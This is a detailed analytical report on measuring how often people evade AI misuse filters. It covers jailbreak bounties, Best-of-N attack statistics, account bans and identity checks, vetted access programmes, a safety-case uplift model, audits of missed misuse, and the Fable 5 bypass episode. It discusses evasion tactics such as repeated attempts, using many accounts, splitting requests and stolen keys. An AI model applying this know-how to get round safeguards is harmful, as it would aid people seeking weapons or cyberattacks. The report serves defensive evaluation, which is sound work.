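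For a company deciding whether to release a model, the institute's result is the safer guide to what a state or a skilled group could do. The bounties are more informative about the far larger number of people with some talent and limited time.

### What these tests can tell us about sampled filters

The filters in all of these exercises screened everything they covered. Nobody seems to have published a test in which people attacked a filter that screens only a random sample.

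A useful test of a sampled filter would give people a project that requires many questions, flag their messages silently, and count how many people finished before a reviewer could have stopped them. A contest to get past a sampled filter that blocks requests would be rather pointless, since most harmful requests would get through undisguised.

The existing tests answer part of the question by measuring how well a classifier recognises harmful messages written by determined people. A disguise that gets past a classifier when it checks every message will also get past it when it checks one in twenty. For a filter that blocks messages, the evasion rate per message in an always-on test is therefore a minimum for the same filter when it only samples messages.

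It is harder to know how people would behave if the filter gave them no feedback. Bounty participants saw each block and changed their approach, so they probably found better disguises than they would have if the filter had flagged messages silently. A sampled filter might therefore catch more of the harmful messages it checks than tests of an always-on filter suggest. But people who never see a block may also spend less time on disguises and finish their questions sooner, which leaves less time for review.

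The exercises also leave out the consequences of being noticed, which are central to sampled flagging. Finding a jailbreak by trial and error triggers the filters many times. When Cunningham and colleagues counted queries, they included only participants who had more than 5 per cent of their queries refused. If a company had checked a random 5 per cent of such a person's queries with the same classifiers, each query would have had at least a 0.25 per cent chance of being flagged. The chance of sending 1,000 queries without a flag would have been at most about 8 per cent. The attacker would often have been noticed before he had a working method, unless he practised on accounts he was willing to lose.

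Tests of cascades could also show whether it is worth randomly checking messages that the first stage clears. An attack can get past a cascade because the first stage doesn't send it to the second, or because the final score is too low even after the second stage examines it. Running the second stage on a random sample of cleared messages can help only in the first case. Cunningham and colleagues don't report which of these happened in the one high-risk attack on their production system.

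Companies could estimate each attacker's evasion rate from the logs of past bounties, without running a new exercise. They could run the classifier on every message, draw thousands of random samples from the results, and count how often each participant would have escaped notice at a given sampling rate. Those participants could see every block, though, so a company would still need at least a small trial with silent flags to find out how much that affects the evasion rate.

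## How access and limits on attempts change the estimate

A user blocked by a filter can usually try again. His chance of eventually getting past it therefore depends on the evasion rate per attempt, how many attempts he can make, what he learns from each failure and what he loses each time he fails.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose a filter blocks 99 per cent of harmful attempts, and every attempt has the same independent chance of getting through. The chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − 0.99^N, or 63 per cent after 100 attempts. If the company closes an account after three blocked attempts, the chance falls to 3 per cent per account. An attacker with ten accounts gets 30 attempts and a 26 per cent chance, while one with 34 accounts gets 102 attempts and a 64 per cent chance. Resending the same words counts as a new attempt only if the filter makes a new random draw for each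 message.

A project that needs many answers is much harder only if the attacker depends on luck for each one. In that case, an account that closes after three blocks yields only 0.03 harmful answers on average, so 50 answers would take about 1,650 accounts. But once he finds a jailbreak that works reliably, he can get the other 49 answers from the same account.

### Attempts that are not independent

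The formula's estimate can be much too high if some requests are more likely to get through than others. As an extreme case, suppose one request in 50 has a 50 per cent chance of getting through on each attempt and the rest have none. The average is still 1 per cent per attempt, but the attacker will never get more than 2 per cent of the requests answered, however often he tries.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model less extreme variation. They give each request its own fixed chance of success per attempt and assume that these chances follow a beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. When N is large, the share of requests that have still not drawn a harmful answer is approximately

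C × N^(−α)

where C is a constant that depends on α and β. If α is small, many requests have almost no chance of getting through, and extra attempts achieve little. When α is 0.1, for example, making ten times as many attempts reduces the unanswered share by only about a fifth.

The table shows the share of requests that get at least one harmful answer in three invented cases. In each case, a single attempt succeeds 1 per cent of the time on average.

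| Attempts per request | Same chance for every request | Chances vary (α = 0.1, β = 9.9) | Even chance for one request in 50, none for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 7% | 2% |
| 100 | 63% | 22% | 2% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 37% | 2% |

A test with one attempt per request can't distinguish these cases. Feng and colleagues made 100 attempts per request and used the results to predict the share answered within 1,000. Their average error was 1.25 or 1.66 percentage points (the paper gives both), compared with 12 for a simple baseline. They tested language models, not separate filters, and warn that the fitted numbers apply only to the requests and the attack used in the test.

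They also found that the attack that works best on the first try may not work best over many tries. Against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, one attack had a lower success rate than another on a single attempt but a higher one by the fifteenth. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a similar reversal between two attacks when the number and arrangement of attempts changed.

More attempts also give the grader more chances to make a mistake. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, asking the same questions repeatedly appeared to succeed 100 per cent of the time when the check looked only for refusal phrases. The rate was 50 per cent when a language model graded the answers and 42 per cent in an informal review by hand. If a grader wrongly counted one failed attempt in 200 as a success, 39 per cent of runs of 100 failed attempts would appear to include at least one success.

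The formula can greatly underestimate an attacker's chance of success if he learns from blocked attempts. Suppose his chance starts at 1 per cent per attempt and rises by a tenth of a percentage point after every block. He keeps what he has learned when an account is banned, so his chance continues to rise on the next account. With ten accounts and three attempts on each, his chance of at least one success is 53 per cent, about twice what it would be without learning.

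### What the attacker knows and sees

Knowing how the filter works raises an attacker's chances, because he can rule out some approaches without spending attempts on them. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) suggest giving a red team full knowledge of the safeguards, or loosening the filter's thresholds, because they expect that a real attacker might put in much more effort than the team. If the team fails even against a loosened filter, that is good evidence that the real one works. A success is harder to interpret, because nobody knows how many hours of extra effort the loosening is equivalent to.

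Visible reasons for a refusal also raise the estimate. An attacker who sees which topic is forbidden knows what to disguise and doesn't have to guess. Honest users need reasons too, so they can rephrase a legitimate question or decide whether to complain. When Anthropic tells Fable 5 users that a classifier has blocked a request, an attacker learns that he has to get past the classifier and not just the model's training. Anthropic reveals less about bans. Its *Identity verification on Claude* lists only broad grounds, such as repeated violations of the usage policy or opening an account from an unsupported location.

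### Rate limits and bans

A rate limit slows an attack without making any single attempt less likely to succeed. The AI Security Institute's automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers needed 660,000 queries. At a hypothetical limit of 1,000 messages a day per account, that attack would take almost two years from one account but less than a week from 100. Rate limits do much less against a skilled person who writes each attempt by hand, because someone working that way rarely reaches the limit.

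How much a ban hinders the attacker depends on how hard it is to replace the account. In the example with three blocks per account, he would lose about 33 accounts on average before his first success. Those bans would delay him by five and a half hours if he can open a new account in ten minutes, but by more than two months if each one takes two days.

A company can't simply ban everyone after three blocks, because its filter also blocks honest users. Someone who sends 200 harmless messages a month to a filter with a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent will be wrongly blocked about once every five months. If blocks never expired, about 43 per cent of such users would reach three within a year. If the company reset the count every month, only about one in 900 would reach three in any given month. But an attacker could then be blocked twice a month without losing the account, and would have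 about a 21 per cent chance of at least one success within a year.

Wrongful blocks, like false flags, won't be randomly distributed among users, so a ban rule based on counts alone would affect biologists and security testers most. This is one reason to require human review before a permanent ban.

### Identity checks

Identity checks lower the estimate by making accounts harder to replace. Anthropic asks for a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and sometimes a live selfie. It rejects photocopies and digital documents. A banned user would therefore need someone else's document and perhaps that person's help with the selfie. Anthropic says verification usually takes less than five minutes, so honest users lose little time.

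Anthropic introduced identity verification for a few uses, and a spokesperson said it applied to a small number of cases with signs of fraud or abuse (Business Today, 2026). Many attackers could presumably open an account without showing a document, and would face a check only after attracting attention.

An attacker also has more to lose if the company has verified their identity, because it can then give the police a name to investigate as well as close the account.

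A company that can't reliably link accounts may miss activity that would be obvious coming from one user. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) found that monitors that judged each account separately caught almost none of the campaigns that used many accounts to copy a model. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) warn in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* that misuse is also hard to detect when it is split into separate, harmless-looking requests.

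### Vetted access to less restricted versions

Some companies now give selected users a version of their model that refuses less. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models do to verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities. In April 2026 OpenAI planned to extend its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, while only about 40 organisations were getting Anthropic's Mythos Preview. In June Anthropic released Mythos 5 only to a small number of trusted partners. It is the same underlying model as Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards.

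By November, OpenAI's programme, now called Daybreak, had two tiers. The lower tier, Daybreak Blue, is for individuals and organisations doing defensive work. Individuals need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key to sign in. Blue users get fewer refusals from some models, but Astra keeps its standard safeguards for them. Individuals can't apply for the higher tier, Daybreak Red, which gives approved organisations specialised cyber models and fewer refusals from Astra. After approval, the user or the organisation still has to turn on the reduced refusals.

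Vetted access can raise or lower the estimate. Suppose an attacker has a 5 per cent chance of getting past the public filter. The company opens a vetted programme and, because professionals no longer depend on the public version, tightens the public filter until his chance falls to 2 per cent. If he also has a separate 1 per cent chance of getting a vetted account that will answer his requests, his overall chance falls from 5 to about 3 per cent. But if his chance of getting such an account is 5 per cent, his overall chance rises to about 7 per cent.

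The benefit of a vetted programme depends on whether the company keeps the public filter strict. Professionals press the company to loosen it. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had been getting high refusal rates from leading models. A vetted programme gives them a less restricted model to use instead.

The chance that an attacker gets a vetted account probably grows with the size of the programme. A security key makes a stolen password much less useful, but it doesn't stop a dishonest employee of an approved organisation. OpenAI forbids customers to share or resell Daybreak access or to build it into products for outside users, because each would let in people it hasn't vetted. A red-team exercise on the public version doesn't measure any of these risks.

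### Money, skill and shared methods

An attacker with more money can make more attempts, which raises the estimate. They can spend it on accounts, on computing for an automated search, or on a method that someone else has found, so money can sometimes make up for a lack of skill.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared a random search for universal jailbreaks with one guided by experts, which gives a rough measure of how much expertise helps. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded more than 75 per cent of the time in at least one field of misuse. On the two models that were susceptible, the guided search found roughly ten times as many universal jailbreaks, and those it found were more likely to work in several fields.

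The same tests show that generalising from one field can be misleading. The guided search found ten universal jailbreaks for biological misuse on xAI's Grok 4.3 and none on its successor, Grok 4.5. In each of the other four fields, it found about as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3, or more.

Shared methods help people with little skill the most, because a method that took specialists months to find may take no skill to copy. A novice's chance of success can rise from almost nothing to nearly an expert's on the day someone publishes such a method, and stay there until the company fixes the filter. A yearly average evasion rate would not show this jump, since nearly all the successes might fall within a few days.

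### Why testers differ from real attackers

Companies often exempt testers from bans because a team that keeps losing its accounts has less time to look for jailbreaks. The test results therefore overstate how often attackers who can't easily replace an account would succeed. A tester who gets through on his 400th attempt, after 399 blocks, is counted as a success, but if accounts were banned after three blocks, he would have lost 133 of them by then. A lone novice would probably never get that far. The test result is about right for a group with thousands of accounts.

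A short test can miss a way past a filter that a large public is likely to find. Suppose one success takes 5,000 hours of work on average. A test of 1,000 hours will find nothing 82 per cent of the time. If 2,000 people then each spend five hours on the filter in the first week after release, they put in 10,000 hours in total, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 86 per cent.

According to Anthropic, the US government learned of the Amazon researchers' bypass within three days of Fable 5's release. The disputed jailbreak claim that SecurityWeek reported also came shortly after the release. Anthropic considered neither serious, but they show how soon new people start finding possible bypasses.

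Testers also have smaller advantages that add up. Cunningham and colleagues gave theirs access to the defended model through an API, which lets a program send requests directly. Testers can often start with the easiest questions, while someone with a real project needs particular answers in a particular order. But testers may also get bored, and they stop working when they are no longer paid.

### The example safety case

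*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to combine all this into a risk estimate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting. The paper's example concerns a hypothetical company and a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The company would have to show that its AI system doesn't add more than a set amount of expected harm.

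Experts on the threat write a set of requests that represents what someone trying to misuse the model would need. Red-team testers then try to get the requests answered, and the company records how many each tester has completed after each hour of work. Each answer scores between 0, for no help, and 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. This gives a curve for each tester of requests answered against time spent. The curve is more useful than a single evasion rate because it shows how long the first answer takes and how much quicker the later ones are.

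During this test, the company tells testers when it would have banned them and adds time to their clocks instead of banning them, so they still have a reason to avoid suspicion. It works out how much time to add from a separate test, in which another red team tries to open new accounts despite the identity checks. Experts then adjust the result for illegal methods that the team can't use. If a tester needs 20 hours to get ten answers and would have lost four accounts, and the separate test shows that opening a new account takes three days, the curve would put the ten answers at 12 days and 20 hours.

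The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that testing every safeguard at once is often impractical. A separate test of bans can also be reused as long as the identity checks stay the same. But Clymer and colleagues describe this test without running it, so they give no measured figure for how much a ban hinders an attacker.

The hypothetical company retrains its filters every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. A tester who found a universal jailbreak could rush through the whole list of requests before the next retraining, while a real attacker would need time to act on each answer. The company therefore also retrains its filters whenever a tester has completed three requests, on the assumption that a novice can't act on more than three answers in a day.

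Clymer and colleagues want the red team to be better than the attackers it represents. They would hire people for their skill in getting past safeguards, pay them a bonus for success and replace those who do much worse than the rest. Testers would not own shares in the company, since a poor result for the safeguards could delay a release and cost them money. They would be able to buy jailbreaks on the black market, as a real attacker could. The company would also buy any jailbreak that became cheap enough for a novice to buy.

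The most realistic option is to tell testers nothing about the right answers and penalise wrong submissions heavily, because a real attacker loses time by acting on a wrong answer. But this works only if testers don't already know the answers, and those who take part repeatedly soon will. Clymer and colleagues withhold the answers and let testers submit up to once every five minutes without a penalty, which makes the test somewhat easier than a real attack.

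### The uplift model

The curves show how long it takes to get past the safeguards. The uplift model estimates how many people would give up because of it. It uses these quantities:

- p_none(t), p_pre(t) and p_post(t) are the chances that someone who works for a time t succeeds in causing harm with no AI system, with an unguarded one and with a guarded one.
- Q is the number of harmful requests a day that he would make of the unguarded system.
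- E(r) is the time he needs to get r requests past the safeguards.

Someone who makes r requests of an unguarded system takes r/Q days. With safeguards, he makes the same progress but takes E(r) longer, so

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

If an attacker needs 100 requests and makes 10 a day, the project takes 10 days without safeguards. If getting past the safeguards takes 40 more days, his chance of success after 50 days is the same as it would have been after 10 days without them. These round numbers are only an illustration, since the paper counts only projects of more than two weeks. The project is still possible, so the effect of the safeguards depends on how many attackers would persist for 50 days.

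To answer it, the model needs a distribution f_T(t) of the time that attackers are willing to invest. The expected harm per year is

R = aD ∫ p(t) f_T(t) dt

where a is the number of people who start a project each year and D is the average damage from a success. The uplift is R calculated with p_post minus R calculated with p_none. (The paper prints p_pre in its formula for the risk without AI, but this appears to be a misprint, since its own definitions call for p_none.)

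Suppose ten people a year start the project, and one in 100 of those who complete all 100 requests succeeds. If the time they are willing to spend follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 20 days, 61 per cent would last the 10 days needed without safeguards, but only 8 per cent would last the 50 days needed with them. The safeguards then reduce the expected number of successes from one in 16 years to one in 122. If one success would be expected every 250 years without any AI, about half of the remaining risk comes from the AI system.

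The result depends heavily on how patient attackers are, which nobody can measure well. If attackers are willing to keep trying for 100 days on average, 90 per cent would still be trying after 10 days and 61 per cent after 50. The same safeguards would then prevent only a third of successes.

Variation between attackers also changes the estimate. Suppose half of them need 5 days to get past the safeguards and the other half need 75, so the average is still 40. In the less patient group, 24 per cent would now finish instead of 8 per cent, and nearly all of those who finished would have needed only 5 days. The model can include this variation because it treats E(r) as a random quantity, but a company that put in only the average would underestimate the risk threefold.

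In the model, a sampled filter could also slow an attacker without blocking any messages. If each harmful message has a 4 per cent chance of being flagged, 100 requests will draw four flags on average. If every flag promptly leads to a ban that delays the attacker by five days, the filter adds about 20 days to the project. If he can replace an account in ten minutes, it adds about 40 minutes.

Clymer and colleagues say that some of the model's assumptions are false but that a company can choose conservative versions. The model assumes that a fixed number of people start projects each year, that their chances of success are independent, and that they make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards. It also assumes that the AI system affects risk only by changing how long a project takes. That seems doubtful for a novice who couldn't do some steps at all without help, though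 the model can roughly represent such a person with a very low p_none(t) at any realistic t.

### A sudden universal jailbreak

A filter can suddenly become much weaker if someone publishes a universal jailbreak, so the company keeps testing after release. In the example, the company commits to bringing risk back down within a month of seeing it approach the limit, by restricting access to the system if necessary.

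Clymer and colleagues checked whether a month is quick enough by simulating many deployments in which attackers start at random times and all the safeguards suddenly fail. Risk rises gradually after the failure because attackers still need time to complete their projects. In the simulation, risk took three months to reach the limit, which left the company two months to spare.

The three-month figure is illustrative and doesn't describe any real system. The paper calls its uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters and its one-month response time arbitrary. It also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people start a project or when. A well-publicised jailbreak could easily attract new attackers, and the limit would then be reached sooner. Making every assumption more cautious can lead to frequent false alarms, and a company may then impose restrictions on itself that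 it doesn't need.

The argument, like sampling for later review, works best against long projects. Clymer and colleagues say that a month would be too slow if a universal jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days, and they leave such threats as an open problem. When an attacker needs only a few answers, r/Q is small and almost all the delay comes from E(r), which can fall to nearly zero once the attacker can copy someone else's method.

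## What deployed systems show

To put real numbers into the uplift model, a company would need to know how many people try to misuse its system and how often they succeed. It can't get this directly from its records, because nothing in them distinguishes a harmful conversation that the filter missed from a harmless one. Most of what a company knows about misuse is therefore about the misuse it caught.

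Companies also publish only part of what they catch. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and Anthropic describes the cases as the most notable and novel, not as typical misuse. A selection like this can't give a rate. If a company published twice as many cases as the year before, misuse might have doubled, or its investigators might have become better at finding it.

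Anthropic also says it found no misuse of Fable or Mythos models in that period, apart from one case of distillation (training a competing model on another model's answers). Strong filters may be the reason, but the public had access to Fable 5 for only about two of the nine months, and misuse that gets past the filters is probably the hardest for investigators to find.

### Estimating what a filter missed

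A company can estimate how many harmful conversations its filter missed by having people review a random sample of those it let through. If they review 2 per cent and find six harmful ones, the estimate is 300 missed conversations (six times 50), with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 110 to 650. The interval is wide because the sample contained only six harmful conversations. If 110 had got through, the sample would contain about two on average, and the chance of finding six or more would be about one in forty. If 650 had got through, the average would be 13, and finding six or fewer would be just as unlikely.

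To get an evasion rate, the company also needs to know how many harmful conversations the filter stopped. If the filter stopped 2,700 in the same period, it missed 300 out of 3,000, or 10 per cent, with an interval from about 4 to 19 per cent. This is a rate per conversation, so the 300 missed conversations could have come from 300 people or from three.

The calculation assumes that the sample is random and that the reviewers make no errors. If they recognise only 80 per cent of harmful conversations, the six they found imply that the filter missed 375. Reviewers may also mistake harmless conversations for harmful ones. If the filter passed a million conversations, the reviewers would read 20,000, and misjudging one harmless conversation in 10,000 would account for two of the six. That error alone would lower the estimate to 200.

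A random sample can still leave out the traffic that matters most. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations to estimate how often GPT-5 models misbehave. The sample excluded Temporary Chats, the Enterprise version, the API, the coding tool Codex and any conversation with an attached file. The paper acknowledges this limitation, and it studied the models' behaviour rather than the users'. An audit of misuse with the same gaps would be much less useful, because attackers can choose to use the services it doesn't sample.

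*Beyond Simulations* (2026) describes an audit in another field, of a mental-health chatbot that should offer crisis resources to users at risk of suicide or self-harm. Clinicians reviewed a random 600 of 20,000 conversations without knowing what the automated systems had decided. The researchers report an upper bound on missed cases of 3/600, or 0.5 per cent of all conversations, which is 100 of the 20,000. If only 200 users had been at risk, the system could have failed half of them without exceeding that bound.

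Attempts to build weapons are presumably much rarer than that, so a simple random sample would have to be enormous. Content platforms face a similar problem, and one solution is to sample suspicious items more heavily and correct for it afterwards. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a system in which risk scores from the platform's enforcement models help guide the sampling, but don't exclude any item or count as evidence that it breaks the rules.

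For example, reviewers might check 20 per cent of the conversations that only just got past a filter and 1 per cent of the rest. If they found four harmful conversations in the first group and two in the second, they would estimate totals of 20 and 200. The overall estimate would depend mostly on the two from the second group, so it would remain uncertain for the misuse that attackers disguise best. The content platform also uses a language model to label its samples, at less than a tenth of the cost of human review. An AI company could therefore afford much larger samples, provided that the labelling model doesn't miss the same misuse as the filter.

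### The nearest thing to a published audit

No AI company appears to have published such an audit for biological, chemical or cyber misuse. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the closest equivalent, a review in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors test and rate its models, because a setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging of flagged messages. About 50,000 people had access and generated roughly 133 million exchanges.

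Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything people had sent through these platforms. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

The result is reassuring about the contractors, but it gives no evasion rate because there was no working filter to evade. Staff also read only transcripts that Sonnet 5 had flagged, so they couldn't learn what it had missed. To show with 95 per cent confidence that no more than 100 dangerous exchanges remained in the unflagged transcripts, reviewers would have had to examine about four million randomly chosen exchanges from them and find none that were dangerous.

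The gap in the filter's coverage may matter more than what the review found. The filter never ran on these exchanges, so an audit of the traffic it passed would not have covered them. Anthropic said that many of the companies that supplied the contractors couldn't have screened out even low-level threat actors. Anthropic concluded that it was now more likely to have other unknown gaps of this kind.

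In a separate incident on the same platforms, a few contractors obtained a key to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included a version of Mythos Preview without its blocking filters for biology. Anthropic found out from an outside tip.

### The suspension and return of Fable 5

Outsiders also found the best-known bypass of a deployed filter. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Two days later, Amazon told senior US officials that its researchers had got past some of the model's safeguards, according to press reports collected in Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*.

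On 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites an Anthropic source who said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Shortly after 5 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including Anthropic employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone that evening.

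The government allowed selected US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier.

In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter. One is the power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is the power to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The firm says that using these grounds against every foreign person worldwide is unprecedented, and notes that the department had previously held that remote access to software was not an export.

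The technical grounds for the directive are less clear. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the letter gave no details of the security concern. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that administration officials claimed Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. The officials also accused Anthropic of not taking their request for a fix seriously, which a source close to Anthropic denied.

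*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one unnamed source who said that officials also suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House hadn't raised this when the two discussed the bypass. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks" (S&P Global, 2026).

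Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and had revealed only minor vulnerabilities that were already public. It argued that if governments recalled models over findings like this, no leading company could release a new one. After further tests, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. It said every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one exploit that had been demonstrated.

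Many outside specialists agreed. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who has advised on international export controls, read the bypass research, which Anthropic gave her, and concluded that it showed ordinary defensive work, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. Dozens of security professionals joined her in an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. The signatories know the field well, but many also use such models in their work and so had something to lose from the controls. Senator Mark Warner accepted that some models might need export restrictions but criticised the lack of a transparent process. But David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, argued that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon is bound to be serious, as Tom's Hardware reports.

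The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that the answers Amazon's researchers obtained added little to what attackers could already do. It is weaker evidence about how much the technique could achieve, because a modest demonstration doesn't show a technique's full potential. Officials seem to have worried about that potential, but there is little public technical evidence for their claim that the bypass gave access to everything. Anthropic says that the Commerce Department's own testing centre, CAISI, judged both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". If so, the order is harder to explain, but only Anthropic's account of the centre's view is public.

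### What "over 99 per cent" measures

Anthropic's figure for the new classifier covers only the technique that Amazon reported. According to Anthropic, the remaining cases may give a user some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. A general evasion rate would have to cover every technique attackers use, weighted by how often they use it, and those weights change once a technique stops working.

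Suppose a filter blocks 99 per cent of attempts with a known technique and 70 per cent of attempts with a newer one. If nine in ten attempts use the known technique, the evasion rate is about 4 per cent. If attackers then notice that the known technique rarely works, and nine in ten attempts use the newer one, the rate rises to about 27 per cent, although the filter hasn't changed.

Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't say how many more, so part of the improvement may come from blocking more of everything. Users had already complained about the first version, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. After the model's return, Moussouris criticised "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders", because software flaws remain whether or not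 a model will help people find them.

Anthropic narrowed the biology filter on 7 August. It had launched the model with a broad filter to avoid delaying the whole release by weeks or months. To narrow the filter, the company rewrote the classifier's list of allowed and forbidden content with advice from experts, then retrained the classifier.

Anthropic says it verified that the new version would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but it gives no evasion rate for either version. The narrower filter may be just as good at stopping weapons work, since most of what it newly allows is questions about health and education, but outsiders can't check this. Within two months of its return, Fable 5 had a stricter cyber filter and a looser biology filter than at launch, so tests from before its release no longer describe the product people use.

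### Cyber misuse in threat reports

Threat reports show what can happen before a company stops attackers, but not how often attackers get past the filters. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which a suspected state-sponsored group had used Claude to carry out attacks autonomously. By September 2026, the company was finding the same method among every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals. Free software now reproduces much of it. Detecting the campaign after the fact let Anthropic act against that group and warn others, but didn't keep the method from spreading.

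The September 2026 report describes another espionage group, whose methods and targets Anthropic considers consistent with Russian state espionage. The group used AI at every stage of its work and targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It stole mail records from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. Anthropic disrupted the operation, but the group had already stolen these records.

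Criminals can move even faster. Anthropic also found several groups of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment. In one case, they began stealing data in bulk within hours of first gaining access. In another, they used a single stolen credential to take full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Reviewing flagged conversations the next morning would be too late to stop either attack.

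One attacker also spent about three weeks attacking other organisations with a victim's stolen key to an AI service. Identity checks don't help much in such cases, because the account belongs to a legitimate customer who has already passed them. The AI provider has to notice a change in how the account is used.

Cyberattacks leave victims, who may discover the damage even if the AI company notices nothing. Microsoft, for example, published its own report in July 2026 on a method of theft that the Russian-linked group used. Two independent lists of campaigns would allow a rough estimate of the total. If an AI company found 40 campaigns involving its model, outside investigators found 30, and 12 were on both lists, the company would have found 40 per cent of the investigators' campaigns. If its 40 were also 40 per cent of the total, there would be about 100 campaigns. The true number would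 probably be higher, because conspicuous campaigns are more likely to appear on both lists.

### Biological and chemical attempts

Much less is public about biological and chemical misuse. Anthropic lists biological misuse among the seven areas in which it disrupted activity between December 2025 and August 2026, so at least some people tried. All of those attempts involved its Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. The list has a separate area for conventional weapons but not for chemical weapons.

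This confirms that attempts occur but doesn't show how many occur or what share gets past the filters. The review of contractor traffic found no clear attempt, but its subjects were paid workers, many of whom had a legitimate reason to ask about dangerous topics.

The total number of bypasses is also harder to estimate from outside evidence for biological misuse than for cyberattacks. Someone who gets a harmful answer about a pathogen and then fails in the laboratory leaves no victim and may never be noticed. A lack of known attacks could therefore mean that filters stop nearly everyone, that filters often fail but the people who get past them can't carry out the remaining steps, or that very few people try.

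### What monitoring costs in privacy

A company has to keep conversations to find misuse in them later. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic began to require 30 days of storage for its most capable models, even for business customers whose contracts had allowed no storage. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt hoping one will work. Employees can't read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can in limited circumstances, such as after an automated flag, and each access goes into a log they can't alter.

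A thirty-day retention period is long enough to reveal a burst of jailbreak attempts, but a biological project may take months. If an attacker spreads questions over ten weeks, the company never holds all of them at once unless it flagged the early ones before deleting them.

The rule lost Anthropic some business. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models because storing confidential data would conflict with their privacy obligations. In August, OpenAI previewed a system that it said could detect risks over time without access to sensitive customer data. Like Anthropic, OpenAI accepted that checking single messages isn't enough. One of its managers gave the example of someone asking about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in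 a later one, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

*Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar compromise that Anthropic announced in September. Customers can keep the data in their own cloud accounts, where Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse. The flags go to the customer, whose staff investigate them, and no Anthropic employee has to read anything.

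This should work well against a stolen key or a dishonest employee, because the customer is then a victim and has a strong reason to act. It would fail if the people who receive the flags were the attackers, although the large, regulated companies that helped design the system are unlikely to be attackers. It would also complicate a random audit of missed misuse, because Anthropic's reviewers would presumably need each customer's permission to read the sampled conversations, and the estimate wouldn't cover traffic from customers who refused.
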